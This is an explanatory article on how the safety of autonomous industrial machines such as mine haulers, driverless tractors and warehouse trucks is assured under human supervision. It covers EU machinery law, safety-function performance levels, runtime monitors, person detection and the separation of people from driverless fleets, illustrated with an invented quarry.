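# Safety assurance of autonomous machines and industrial fleets under human supervision

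## Autonomous machines, industrial fleets and the people who supervise them

Autonomous mobile machinery is machinery that moves as it works and has a mode in which its essential safety functions operate without an operator's permanent involvement. This definition follows the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. Examples include haul trucks and loaders in mines and quarries, tractors that work fields without a driver, driverless industrial trucks in warehouses and factories, and yard vehicles that move containers and trailers around ports and depots. *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), the NSW Resources Regulator's guideline for mines in New South Wales, also covers dozers, graders, water carts, excavators and blast-hole drill rigs.

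These machines seldom work alone. Several of them usually share one site under a common traffic and task system, and together they make up a fleet. A few people, sometimes only one, watch the fleet, usually from a distance. The supervisor is the person responsible for watching the machines and intervening when needed. The device for doing so, the supervisory function, relays information and alerts from a machine and accepts a limited set of orders in return. (Mines also use "supervisor" for the foreman of a shift, which is a different job.)

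### Industrial sites and public roads

Driverless cars share much of their technology with autonomous industrial machines but work in a different setting. In *Safety risk sources of autonomous mobile machines*, Malm, Tiusanen and colleagues (2022) based this contrast partly on risk assessments of port, mining and forest machines at VTT, the Finnish research centre where they work. A car drives individually and at high speed, and its safety depends on its onboard systems. An industrial machine is typically slower and managed by a central traffic control system, and access controls often determine whether it may enter an area such as an intersection.

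The company that runs a site also controls its roads, so a quarry manager, unlike a carmaker, can move a junction where the machines' sensors work poorly. WorkSafe WA's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026) is a code of practice that guides mine operators in drawing up traffic management plans and in designing and maintaining haul roads. Jean-Christophe Blaise of INRS, the French research institute for occupational safety, argues in KANBrief's *Driverless mobile machines* (2025) that the levels of autonomy used for cars do not readily transfer to machines, because machines fall under different laws and therefore different design requirements.

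Industrial sites also differ a good deal. In a warehouse, the floor is flat, the light is steady, and a truck can rely on a laser scanner that stops it before it touches anything. The international standard for driverless industrial trucks typically limits them to 1.2 metres per second in a restricted area. Malm and colleagues note that this speed is too low to be productive outdoors. At higher speeds, however, the sensors often cannot detect obstacles far enough ahead. Dust, fog and mud also degrade them, and they cannot detect anything around corners. Outdoor sites therefore add site-wide protection, such as access control and safe traffic control. Standards for autonomous tractors, by contrast, concentrate on the individual machine and what it carries.

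A driverless site is rarely empty of people. Many sites set aside an autonomous zone for driverless machines, which people and crewed vehicles may enter only under set conditions. People enter these zones every day. The NSW Resources Regulator lists workplace inspections, repairs, road maintenance, service vehicles and shift changes on manually operated plant as reasons for entry.

In this invented example, a quarry is preparing a pilot deployment, a first, limited period of real operation on a working site. Four driverless haulers carry rock from the face to a crusher, and one supervisor watches all four. The haulers' top speed is 40 km/h, or about 11 metres per second, roughly nine times the warehouse figure. Together they run 10,000 machine-hours a year, or 2,500 hours each. A person still operates the excavator that loads them, others drive the grader and the water cart, and fitters come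 and go in pick-up trucks.

### The control loop and where people enter it

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as a repeating cycle. The system senses its surroundings, builds an understanding of them, decides what to do and acts, and its action changes what it senses next. In a hauler, the first two steps correspond to sensing, the third to planning and the fourth to actuation.

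The hauler might carry laser scanners, radar, cameras and satellite positioning, which a computer uses to work out where the machine is, how fast it is going and what is near it. The computer also uses a map that surveyors supply before the first trip. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the Department of Mines and Petroleum, lists failure to update survey plans among the human errors that can send a machine where it should not go. During operation, if the software cannot classify an object, the supervisor can look at the camera picture and report whether it is a boulder or a patch of dust.

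The planning software then computes a path and a speed, which must stay within the machine's operating limits: the places, speeds, weather, tasks and traffic for which there is a demonstrated safety record or an argument that the machine is safe. Engineers and site managers set those limits in advance. The supervisor can approve a detour or place a waypoint that leads the hauler around a spill.

Actuation turns the plan into steering, throttle, braking and tipping. A person can intervene by sending a stop command from the control room or a button on the machine, or by taking over the driving.

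A slower loop for the whole site runs around the four single-machine loops. Its centre is the fleet management system, the software that assigns routes, tasks and rights of way. *Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-inspired Adaptive Direct Policy Guidance for Truck Dispatching* (2025) describes the usual sequence in an open-pit mine. A truck leaves its charging site and requests a loading point, then requests a dumping point once it is full and another loading point once it is empty. Breakdowns, blasting and road closures repeatedly disrupt the schedule. Where trucks have drivers, a dispatcher assigns them work using position and status data from the whole fleet, as *Deep learning for predicting hauling fleet production capacity under uncertainties* (2025) describes for a large open-pit mine. In a driverless fleet, the assignment goes straight to the machine. A person can still change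 it, close a road so that the grader can work, or lock a whole area against traffic. The site loop is becoming more important as the industry moves "beyond driverless trucks to coordinated fleets" (Gonzalez, *Autonomous mining's next challenge*, 2026).

A supervisor who orders a restart sets a stationary machine in motion. The Department of Mines and Petroleum lists remote restart of a vehicle by someone without adequate situation awareness as a risk. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Fitters approach the hauler in person, switch it out of autonomous mode and isolate it, and their safety depends on no person or software switching it back.

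### Driving, assisting and supervising

In manual driving, a person in the cab steers, brakes and looks out of the window. In teleoperation, a person still drives continuously, but from a distance, through cameras and a radio link. The link adds delay, and the driver loses the feel of the machine. The NSW Resources Regulator warns that operators removed from the mine lose sight, hearing, touch and smell as sources of information, so a developing fault can go unnoticed until it becomes a more serious incident.

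Remote assistance starts with a request from the machine. In a 2025 tutorial on road vehicles reported by Future Transport News, Siddartha Khastgir and Soyeon Kim of the University of Warwick gave the examples of a person confirming whether a detected object is an obstacle, or supplying a waypoint. The vehicle does its own driving throughout. Help comes only if the software detects a problem, so a pedestrian missed by a hauler's sensors will not trigger a request.

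A supervisor with a right to intervene watches the machine, receives alerts, and may act on what they see or on an alert without waiting for a request. For farm robots, CEMA, the association of European farm machinery makers, describes a person who monitors the machine in autonomous mode and can stop and restart it. Khastgir and Kim's category of remote monitoring is narrower, because their monitors observe without intervening directly.

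The same person may do several of these things in one shift. At the quarry, the supervisor might spend the morning watching, answer a query at eleven about a fallen rock, and teleoperate a hauler out of soft ground after lunch. Each switch changes what the supervisor needs to know and how quickly.

Engineers distinguish between having a person "in the loop" and "on the loop". With a person in the loop, the machine needs a human decision before it proceeds, so the hauler waits at the blocked road until the supervisor approves the detour. With a person on the loop, the machine proceeds unless somebody stops it. The difference matters most when the supervisor is distracted, busy with another machine or cut off by a radio fault. An in-the-loop design then reduces production, while an on-the-loop design leaves the hauler driving with nobody effectively watching, unless its control system stops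 it when contact fails. The term "human-in-the-loop control" covers both arrangements, because it refers to any design in which a person's decision or possible intervention is part of how the machine is governed.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a finer description. It separates four types of function that a designer can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can have its own level of automation, from low to high. For decisions, the paper uses a ten-point scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. The quarry's hauler has no single level on this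 scale, because its emergency braking is near the top and its detours are at level 5.

The model was meant to help designers choose what to automate and how far, on the premise that automation changes human work and does not merely replace it. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, criticised one-dimensional scales of this kind in a 2020 text on the STS Roundtable site because they can represent only cases in which more automation means less human control. A hauler with strong automatic braking and a supervisor who can also stop it has a good deal of both automation and human control. Sheridan had remarked in 2000 that people took the published levels more seriously than he and his colleagues had expected.

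### Hazard, risk and the order of protection

European Union machinery law defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, and risk as a combination of the probability of an injury and its severity. A moving, loaded hauler is always a hazard, but the risk is close to nil on an empty road and considerable when a fitter steps out from behind a parked water cart. The NSW Resources Regulator takes one death as the maximum reasonable consequence when an operating machine of this kind unintentionally meets a person, and several deaths when it meets a group. Severity is hard to reduce with machines this heavy, so most protective effort goes into making such encounters unlikely.

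When a machine cannot continue safely, it should go to a safe state, usually stationary with the brakes on. Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum reflected this preference when it required incident reports for machines that fail to stop on command, but not for those that fail to start. Stopping can still cause harm because, as Malm and colleagues point out, a machine may come to rest where it is unstable or where it overheats. If the brakes fail, a driver might steer towards where the damage would be least, whereas an autonomous machine tries to follow its set route.

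Safety engineers reduce risk in a settled order, which EU law makes binding on manufacturers:

1. Design the hazard out, or make the risk as small as the design allows.
2. Add protective measures, such as guards and detection devices, against the risks that remain.
3. Tell users about whatever risk is left, and specify the training and personal protective equipment they need.

The order puts measures built into the machine or the site first because they work whether or not anybody remembers them. At the quarry, a separate road for pick-up trucks prevents most encounters between people and haulers, and a scanner that triggers the brakes deals with some of the rest. A rule that fitters must radio before entering works only when they follow it.

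The supervisor is hard to place in this list. The alert on the screen is a device and so belongs with the protective measures, but it protects no one until the supervisor notices it, understands it and presses the button. Separation is also hard to place, because it can rely on a protective device, such as a gate that halts every hauler when it opens, or on an instruction, such as a sign on a post.

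Someone has to show that the mixture a site chooses is enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. The quarry's safety case would have to cover its four haulers operating on its own roads under one supervisor.

### Three views of where safety should rest

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of an international workshop, describes how to make such an argument for autonomous systems as still an open problem. Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about which protection to rely on most. Most working sites combine several, so the disagreement is mainly about which of them must still work when the others have failed.

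On one view, the machine's own sensors, brakes and control system should keep people from harm even if the supervisor does nothing. Its safety functions, the ones whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, should be reliable enough to protect people without the supervisor's help.

Others would rely mainly on separation, using fences, gates, access rules and road layout to keep people and driverless machines from being in the same place at the same time. Pedestrians' safety would then not depend on a machine's sensors detecting them.

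The remaining view is that the supervisor is part of the protection. *Safety and Highly Automated Machinery* (De Koning, 2025) defines controllability as the machine's ability to prevent harm through its own timely reactions together with the supervisor's intervention when an event requires it. In this view, designers cannot foresee every situation, so the safety case should include a person who can recognise an unfamiliar one and stop the fleet, and the design should account for the limits of human attention.

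## The view that the machine must protect people without help from a supervisor

The clearest statement of this view is Annex III of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The directive that the Regulation replaces was written on the assumption that every mobile machine had a driver (on board, on foot beside it or at a remote control), and it had no requirements for driverless machines.

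One argument for this view is that a manufacturer can know and control more about the machine than about its supervision. The company that builds a hauler chooses its scanner, computer and brakes, but not who will supervise it three years later, how many machines that person will watch, or how alert they will be at four in the morning. It can estimate how often a brake valve will stick, but it has no comparable figure for how often a supervisor will miss an alert. Protection on each machine also keeps working when the radio link drops, and it does not weaken when the quarry grows from four haulers to twelve.

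Blaise adds in KANBrief that engineers have never managed to eliminate collisions between people and crewed machines by technical means, so the driver is responsible for using the machine safely. A driverless machine has nobody in that role, so something other than human intervention must prevent collisions, and Blaise says this should ideally be a technical solution.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

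Under the definitions in section 3.1.1 of the annex, the essential safety functions of autonomous mobile machinery must work without an operator's permanent involvement. A hauler that needs somebody to watch the camera picture continuously for pedestrians is therefore not autonomous in the legal sense, even if it steers itself well. The definition also refers to the machine's travel and working area, so a hauler could meet it in one quarry but not in another with steeper ramps or thicker dust.

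The same section defines a driver as an operator responsible for the machine's movement, who may guide it by remote control. When the quarry's supervisor teleoperates a hauler out of soft ground, the supervisor becomes a driver and the rules for remote-controlled machines apply. These machines must stop automatically if the driver loses control, or if they receive a stop signal, detect a fault in a safety-related part, or do not receive a validation signal in time.

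Section 3.1.1 describes supervision as "remote non permanent surveillance", so a supervisor need not watch the machine constantly. Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, requires designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Section 3.2.4 limits the orders a supervisor can give through the supervisory function to stopping the machine, starting it, and moving it to a safe position and a safe state. The function must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational.

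The list does not include approving a detour or placing a waypoint, unless the purpose is to bring the machine to safety. The quarry may therefore need a separate channel for such orders, perhaps through the fleet management system. Read literally, the visibility condition also covers stopping, so a supervisor whose camera picture had frozen could not stop the hauler through the supervisory function. This is very unlikely to be intended, because section 1.2.1 requires that nothing impede automatic or manual stopping.

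The machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and safe positioning, along with alerts about dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. This rule applies to the supervisory device, which can be active while the supervisor is looking at another hauler, so it does not make the supervisor part of the protection.

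The central requirement, in Section 3.3, is that the control system must perform the safety functions "by itself", even when somebody gives orders through the supervisory function. Suppose a fitter is crouching in front of a stationary hauler, out of the camera's view, and the supervisor orders a restart. If the hauler relies on detection to protect people, it must detect the fitter and remain stationary.

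Section 3.3.3 allows two forms of protection. The machine can work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around its perimeter, or it can carry devices that detect any nearby person, domestic animal or other obstacle that could create a risk. The manufacturer's risk assessment determines whether the machine needs one or both. Each must work without the supervisor, although an enclosure is as much part of the site as of the machine.

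Section 1.2.1 sets more general rules for control systems. Hardware faults, errors in the control logic, reasonably foreseeable human errors and lost wireless connections must not lead to hazardous situations. The system must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazard. Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and its software-based safety systems must keep records of safety-related decisions for a year.

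Manufacturers are still waiting for an official guide on how to interpret the rules for driverless machines. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running report by an Austrian-German compliance software firm, listed the official guide's notes on autonomous mobile machinery as unfinished on 11 November 2026. The official guide will not be legally binding, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

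### How engineers build a safety function

In a safety function, a sensor measures something, logic determines whether the measurement calls for action, and an actuator carries out the action. On the quarry's hauler, a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object, and a safety controller compares that distance with a limit. If the object is too close, a valve releases the pressure that holds the brakes off, and springs apply them. This arrangement also stops the hauler if a hose bursts or the battery dies.

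Engineers distinguish between safe and dangerous failures. If the scanner reports an obstacle on an empty road, the failure is safe because the hauler only stops unnecessarily. If it reports an empty road when somebody is standing there, the failure is dangerous because the person is no longer protected, and nobody may notice. Any component of the safety function can fail dangerously, so the rates of dangerous failure add up. A scanner with 0.4 dangerous failures per million hours, a controller with 0.1 and a brake valve with 0.5 make a safety function with one dangerous failure per million hours.

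Redundancy and diagnostics bring the rate down. Redundancy is a second channel that can do the job if the first fails. Diagnostics are automatic checks that find a fault before anyone needs the function, for example by briefly operating a valve to see whether the pressure drops.

Some invented figures show how redundant channels and regular testing work together. Suppose each detection channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour, and fitters test it every 1,000 hours. With two independent channels, protection is lost only if both fail between the same two tests. That happens at a rate of roughly (10⁻⁵)² × 1,000, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times lower than with one channel.

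However, the channels are never fully independent. If one failure in fifty has a cause that disables both, such as a fault in a shared power supply or a splash of mud across both lenses, this adds 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, twice the contribution of all the independent failures. More frequent testing would nearly eliminate the independent contribution but would not help with a shared cause that the tests cannot detect, so engineers often combine sensors that work on different principles, such as radar and laser.

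ISO 13849-1, the international standard for safety-related parts of control systems, defines performance levels from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The last column applies these ranges to the quarry's 10,000 machine-hours a year.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Expected dangerous failures a year at the quarry, per function |
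|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 to 1 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.03 to 0.1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.0001 to 0.001 |

One dangerous failure per million hours is the boundary between performance levels c and d. At that rate, the quarry should expect each function to fail dangerously about once in a hundred years across all four haulers. If every hauler has five such functions, the quarry should expect one dangerous failure in twenty years. A failure can injure someone only if a person is in the hauler's path before the fault is discovered.

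Designers choose the required level based on how severe the injury could be, how often or how long people are in danger, and whether they could get out of the way. A hauler can kill, and a person on foot has little chance of dodging it. The standard's method therefore requires level d if people seldom come near the haulers and level e if they often do. Even an engineer who wants safety to rest on the machine can thus lower the level it must meet by keeping people away.

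### Runtime monitors

A scanner that triggers the brakes is simple enough to analyse part by part, but the software that plans the hauler's path is too complex for that. It combines data from many sensors, may include neural networks, and changes with each update. Instead of relying on this software to be safe, designers can add a runtime monitor, a simple component that watches the software and overrides it when the hauler is about to cross a safety limit.

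Dantas, Kondeva and Nigam (2020), in *Less Manual Work for Safety Engineers*, list monitors, voters and watchdogs among the "safety patterns" that engineers use to control faults. A voter compares the outputs of several channels and typically selects the majority result. A watchdog reacts when a regular signal fails to arrive.

The best-known design for a monitor with a fallback is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. It has a complex controller for normal work, a plain and thoroughly checked fallback controller, and a switching rule. On a hauler, the fallback might do nothing except brake firmly while holding the lane. The following steps repeat many times a second:

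1. The complex controller produces its next steering and speed command.
2. The monitor calculates every state the hauler could be in after carrying out that command, allowing for measurement error. A state here includes position, speed and load.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still bring the hauler safely to rest from each of those states.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the monitor discards the command and the fallback takes over at once.

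The states from which the fallback succeeds form the recoverable region, R. If the hauler starts inside R and the monitor passes only commands that keep it there, the fallback is always available, whatever the complex controller does and even if its software is wrong. Engineers can sometimes prove this property mathematically for a monitor, but they cannot realistically do so for the whole planning system.

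Under this rule, the monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed, so the hauler must begin to brake before the clear road ahead becomes shorter than its stopping distance. On a wet ramp, that distance grows and R shrinks. A monitor that cannot measure wetness has to use the wet-ramp stopping distance at all times, so the haulers descend slowly even when the ramp is dry.

The guarantee also depends on what the monitor can detect. If the monitor and the planner take their list of obstacles from the same camera software, both calculations will omit any person missing from that list, and the hauler will drive on in a state that only appears recoverable. Designers therefore prefer to give the monitor its own sensor.

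### The safety reasoning module

An ordinary safety function has one fixed response, such as stopping the machine when somebody breaks a light beam. De Koning proposes adding a safety reasoning module that would analyse the risk in real time, using sensor data with either written rules or AI, and choose the protection the situation needs. Ordinary safety functions would then carry it out.

In *Technical design requirements of a safety reasoning module for run-time risk reduction*, De Koning, Minav and Ghabcheloo (2025) examined this idea for a tree harvester's automatic feeding of logs for stem inspection. For this task, the supervisor currently has to be in the cab, where they could be harmed. The module would have to stop the process within half a second of detecting danger, according to Tampere University's *Conceptual safety system could protect humans when working with automated machines*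 (2025). De Koning et al. concluded that existing hardware and software constrain the module, and that reducing the risk enough in this case while meeting machine safety standards may not be feasible.

This is a demanding case, and a supervisor in a control room would not face the same danger. The module is still a design on paper, so nobody has yet shown that it works. It also only partly supports the view that the machine must protect people on its own, because it is partly meant to preserve the supervisor's ability to intervene. De Koning also told the university that automation moves risk rather than removing it.

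Engineers can trust a runtime monitor because it is simple, but a module that uses AI to reason about risk is complex and so harder to trust. If the module can only add protection, by slowing the hauler earlier than the fixed function would, its mistakes reduce production. A module that can postpone or soften a stop needs the same proof of reliability as the brakes, because its mistakes can kill people.

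### Whether machines detect people reliably enough

The detection route in the Regulation depends on how well the detectors work. KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, brings together employers, employees, the federal and state governments and the accident insurers. In *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025), KAN takes the position that people must be detected "sufficiently reliably" and that the safety level of current assistance systems is too low for this.

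Assistance systems are optional aids that help a driver notice people near a machine, and EU law does not treat them as protective devices. KAN argues that a manufacturer cannot remove the driver and then call such an aid a safety function. It does not claim that adequate detection is impossible. KAN also expects driverless farm machines to bring benefits, since at least half of all accidents on manually operated ones happen while people climb on or off.

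KAN sets a high standard for farmland because the public can generally walk onto it. Detection has to work for children and people with impaired abilities as well as for trained workers. It also has to cover whatever a tractor is pulling. KAN would have the tractor's safety system check the implement and prevent the tractor from moving off if the combination is unsafe. European Union law leaves a gap here. The Machinery Regulation excludes tractors covered by the separate tractor regulation, except for machinery mounted on them, and Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture*, point out that the tractor regulation does not address autonomous vehicles.

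Piovaccari and colleagues compare a Japanese and a French protocol for testing whether machines detect people. Both use a standard obstacle that represents a seated person. In the Japanese test, engineers place three of these obstacles in front of the tractor and three behind it, across an outer warning zone and an inner hazard zone. The tractor has to warn people nearby and stop without touching anything. There is no separate test with a human figure.

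The French protocol uses a heated child dummy, which stands in the field or lies along or across the machine's path. Another French test puts the machine in a chamber with artificial fog and rain, but uses the standard obstacle instead of the child dummy. KAN asks for dummies of both adults and children, in everyday clothing and in postures that include kneeling. A machine could pass either French test without being tested on a kneeling adult or on a child in fog.

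Blaise judges the wider market more harshly than KAN does. He writes that some manufacturers sell driverless machines with a compliance label before the machines are mature. Safety scanners cannot cover every scenario a moving machine may meet, so its safety still depends heavily on organisational measures such as clear working areas, signs and training. He leaves open whether anyone can currently guarantee that such a machine complies with the new Regulation. He objects to the present state of the technology but shares the aim of building safety into the design, and he wants these defects fixed as soon as possible.

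### Gaps in the rules for showing compliance

A manufacturer also has to demonstrate that the protection is good enough, usually by following technical standards. De Koning and Ghabcheloo (2023), in *Machine safety conformance limitations for highly automated and autonomous heavy-duty mobile machinery*, found six topics on which EU machine safety rules made this difficult. Applied to the quarry, they might look like this:

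- **Run-time failures.** A scanner drifts out of alignment halfway through a shift, long after the morning check.
- **Algorithmic failures.** Every component works, but the software classifies a person in a dust cloud as dust.
- **Convoluted architecture.** So many computers share the work that engineers struggle to isolate one chain of sensor, logic and actuator and give it a performance level.
- **Data-driven intended behaviour.** The hauler's behaviour comes from training examples, so there is no written rule to check it against.
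- **Quality of integration.** The radar, the brakes and the planning software come from three suppliers. Each part is sound, but they disagree about how old a measurement may be.
- **Limits of formal verification.** A mathematical proof covers a model of the hauler, and the real one has worn tyres and a lopsided load.

De Koning and Ghabcheloo criticised the law as it stood before the new Regulation took effect, and lawmakers have since addressed some of their criticism. The Regulation treats software that performs a safety function as a safety component when a company sells it separately. It also requires manufacturers to assess the risks from foreseeable changes in self-evolving behaviour and from several machines working together as a whole. The second requirement matters for fleets because two haulers that are safe individually can still block each other's escape route.

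The manufacturer lacks an agreed method. De Koning argued in 2025 that the new requirements had made the task harder, because it was unclear which standards a highly automated machine should meet and to what extent. In April 2026 the European Commission had nearly finished reviewing about 670 existing standards and planned to restrict their use where they do not cover new requirements such as AI safety. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2026), the experts drafting the official guide, reported a "wide variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the EU has since decided to put the main technical requirements for these functions into the Machinery Regulation instead of applying them through the AI Act.

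The Regulation's requirements are mandatory, but where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, the machine must come as close to it as possible. Someone who wants safety to rest on the machine can read this as realistic, while a sceptic will point out that it lets a machine onto the market with the weakness the requirement was meant to remove.

### Learned perception and failure rates

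The hardest objection concerns detection software that learns from examples. Performance levels work well for valves and relays, which wear out or break at rates that engineers can measure. But a neural network can fail to recognise a kneeling fitter when nothing has broken. It will make the same mistake again in the same conditions, and so will a second copy of it.

The number of such errors depends on how often people appear and in what conditions. Suppose, in another invented example for the quarry, that people come into the haulers' path 500 times a year and the software misses one person in 10,000. That gives 0.05 misses a year, five times the 0.01 for a hardware function at the boundary between levels c and d. If 25 of those encounters happen in thick dust, where the software misses one person in 100, the dust alone adds about 0.25 misses a year, even though the hardware fails no more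 often and its performance level is unchanged.

According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), machine learning has traditionally relied on the assumption that a system will work in conditions with the same statistical pattern as those it was trained in. This assumption fails in a quarry whenever the season changes or the face moves. Similarly, according to the Fraunhofer IESE's *Pioneering situation aware autonomy and safety*, the surroundings of off-road machines have in effect become part of the system that engineers must assess. In *Design considerations of a perception system*, Lee, Schätzle and colleagues (2023) found little research on a general approach to designing and assessing perception for farm machines.

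One reply is to keep learned software out of the safety function. The neural network can plan the route and recognise road signs, while a certified scanner stops the hauler according to a fixed rule. This can work at low speed, as it does in warehouse trucks. Outdoors, the scanner's short range and the weather limits that Malm and colleagues describe may force a hauler protected this way to drive far more slowly than the quarry operator would like.

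Another reply is to narrow the operating limits. If the software performs badly in thick dust, a separate dust sensor can slow or stop the haulers, which removes the 25 dangerous encounters from the calculation. This works well for conditions that somebody has thought of and a sensor can measure. For other conditions, the National Academies suggest training systems to keep risk below a set tolerance across a range of possible conditions, but present this as a research task and note that the field lacks the benchmark data for it.

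### The cost of needless stops

A machine that protects people by stopping whenever someone might be in its way will often stop when no one is there. If dust or a bird triggers one needless stop every five machine-hours, a quarry whose fleet works 10,000 machine-hours a year will have 2,000 such stops. At six minutes each, they take up 200 hours, or 2 per cent of the fleet's working time, which many quarries would accept. At one stop an hour the loss is 10 per cent, and the manager will question whether the scanner has to be so sensitive.

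Making a detector less sensitive reduces needless stops, but it also means missing more people. Section 1.2.1 forbids changes to settings that could lead to a hazardous situation, which rules out turning the scanner down. But the manufacturer still has to choose the original setting, and its wish to sell the machine puts pressure on that choice. Frequent stops also mean frequent restarts, and a supervisor who has cleared 300 stops caused by dust will expect dust the next time. The control system's duty to protect people "by itself" is meant to cover this case, since the hauler must still detect the fitter when the supervisor orders it to move. However, if the scanner correctly detects the fitter and then stops detecting them, the restart goes ahead.

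Designers can reduce stops without giving up protection. With the warning and hazard zones used in the farm machinery tests, a machine can sound an alarm when an obstacle is at a distance and stop only when it is close. A hauler could slow down in the outer zone to give its sensors more time to tell a person from a dust cloud. A second type of sensor also helps, provided that either one can stop the machine when the other cannot detect the obstacle. Requiring both to detect an obstacle before the machine brakes will reduce false alarms, but the machine will miss more people.

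If a manufacturer cannot make detection reliable at a speed that is practical for the quarry, the other option under section 3.3.3 is to enclose the zone where the haulers run.

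## The view that people and driverless machines should be kept apart

If people are kept out of the area where a driverless haul truck works, the truck cannot hit them, even if mud covers its scanner or its software cannot tell a person from dust. Large mines built their driverless fleets on this reasoning. Roy Hill, an iron ore mine in Western Australia, began converting its 96 haul trucks to driverless operation in March 2023. *Autonomous mining*, a feature in the trade magazine MINE, reports that the trucks run in dedicated autonomous zones.

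In the earlier example of an invented quarry, the detection software missed about 0.3 people a year. If separation prevents 99 of every 100 encounters, that figure falls to 0.003 without anyone having to improve the software or measure how often it fails. This assumes that people in the remaining encounters are no harder to detect than the others. They may well be harder to detect, since some may have wandered in by mistake in fog.

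Separation is also easier to check than learned software, because an inspector can measure a bank of earth and try a gate. It suits mixed fleets such as Roy Hill's, which runs Caterpillar and Hitachi trucks together. It also permits higher speeds, because a hauler that detects an obstacle too late in a zone without people damages only machinery. The Department of Mines and Petroleum made a similar case in its 2015 code of practice for autonomous mining. It argued that although designers intend automation systems to be intrinsically safe, the best way to reduce risk further is to minimise interactions when planning and scheduling the mine.

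### How an autonomous zone works

ISO 17757 is the international standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines. Its first edition, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), describes an access control system that monitors and authorises the movement of people and equipment into and out of an autonomous zone. The system may be a physical barrier or a virtual or electronic one.

Mines often use windrows, long banks of earth, as physical barriers. A virtual boundary, or geofence, is a line on the software's map. It restrains haulers that follow the map but does not stop a pick-up whose driver takes a wrong turn, so the site also needs signs, gates and a way to detect intruders.

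Suppose a fitter has to repair a hauler that has stopped halfway up the quarry's ramp. A typical visit might go like this:

1. The fitter stops at the gate and radios the control room with the vehicle's number, the destination and the job.
2. The supervisor checks that the pick-up appears on the site map. It carries a locating device that reports its position by radio. A vehicle without one needs an escort that has one.
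3. The fleet management system assigns the pick-up a lane and gives it right of way. Each hauler has permission only for the stretch of road ahead of it, so the system can withhold the next stretch until the pick-up has passed.
4. The supervisor grants permission and the gate opens. The system keeps a buffer around the pick-up and stops any hauler about to enter it. If a vehicle enters without permission, the haulers in that area stop.
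5. At the broken-down hauler, the fitter takes it out of autonomous mode and locks it out before boarding.
6. After the repair, the fitter removes the lock and drives out. The control room confirms that the area is clear before anyone returns the hauler to autonomous mode.

Radio faults need a separate safeguard, so each hauler sends or receives a regular "heartbeat" signal and stops if the signal fails. Crewed vehicles need a heartbeat as well, because a pick-up whose locating device has failed disappears from the map while it is still on the road. If its heartbeat is lost, the system has to stop the haulers nearby.

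Lock-out protects the fitter from a restart even if the supervisor forgets that somebody is on the ramp, because a padlock keeps the machine isolated. WorkSafe WA's 2026 code on mine roads and traffic describes the sequence for any mobile machine. Maintenance workers identify every energy source, isolate it, and attach a padlock and tag. They then release stored energy, such as hydraulic pressure, and try to start the machine to prove that the isolation works.

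### What ISO 17757 requires

The first edition of ISO 17757 requires every autonomous machine to have a means for people to stop it from a safe distance and an on-board means of stopping itself. If a site has a remote supervisor system, the supervisor must be able to stop all the machines under their control at once. Where the risk assessment shows a need, the site must also have a separate remote stop, a mobile device that a fitter, for example, could carry to halt every machine within a set range. After either kind of stop, the machines stay still until an operator intervenes.

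Suppliers should state the expected and maximum delay before the brakes begin to act. Each machine must also show its mode, and ISO recommends a flashing blue light for autonomous operation and flashing green for manual. Another signal shows "approach mode", in which the machine will not move unless somebody on board intervenes. This mode protects the fitter from the remote restart described earlier, provided the fitter waits for the signal before walking up.

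The second edition, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), replaced the first, and ISO confirmed it as current in 2024. BSI's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), the British standards body's page on that edition, adds that a machine must be able to stay in a safe state even if one of its positioning mechanisms fails. This matters for separation because a hauler that has lost its position cannot determine which side of a geofence it is on.

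The first edition of the standard covers perception as well as separation. It lists failing to detect an object, or detecting it late, among the risks.

### What the Western Australian codes require

Western Australia's 2015 code calls for separating the driverless fleet from crewed operations "where possible". Under the code, mine planners should control entry and exit points, provide perimeter protection and signs, and consider separate roads for light vehicles. The system should shut down to a safe condition if part of it fails. The code's working group held a joint workshop with the ISO committee while both groups were preparing their documents, partly to keep them consistent.

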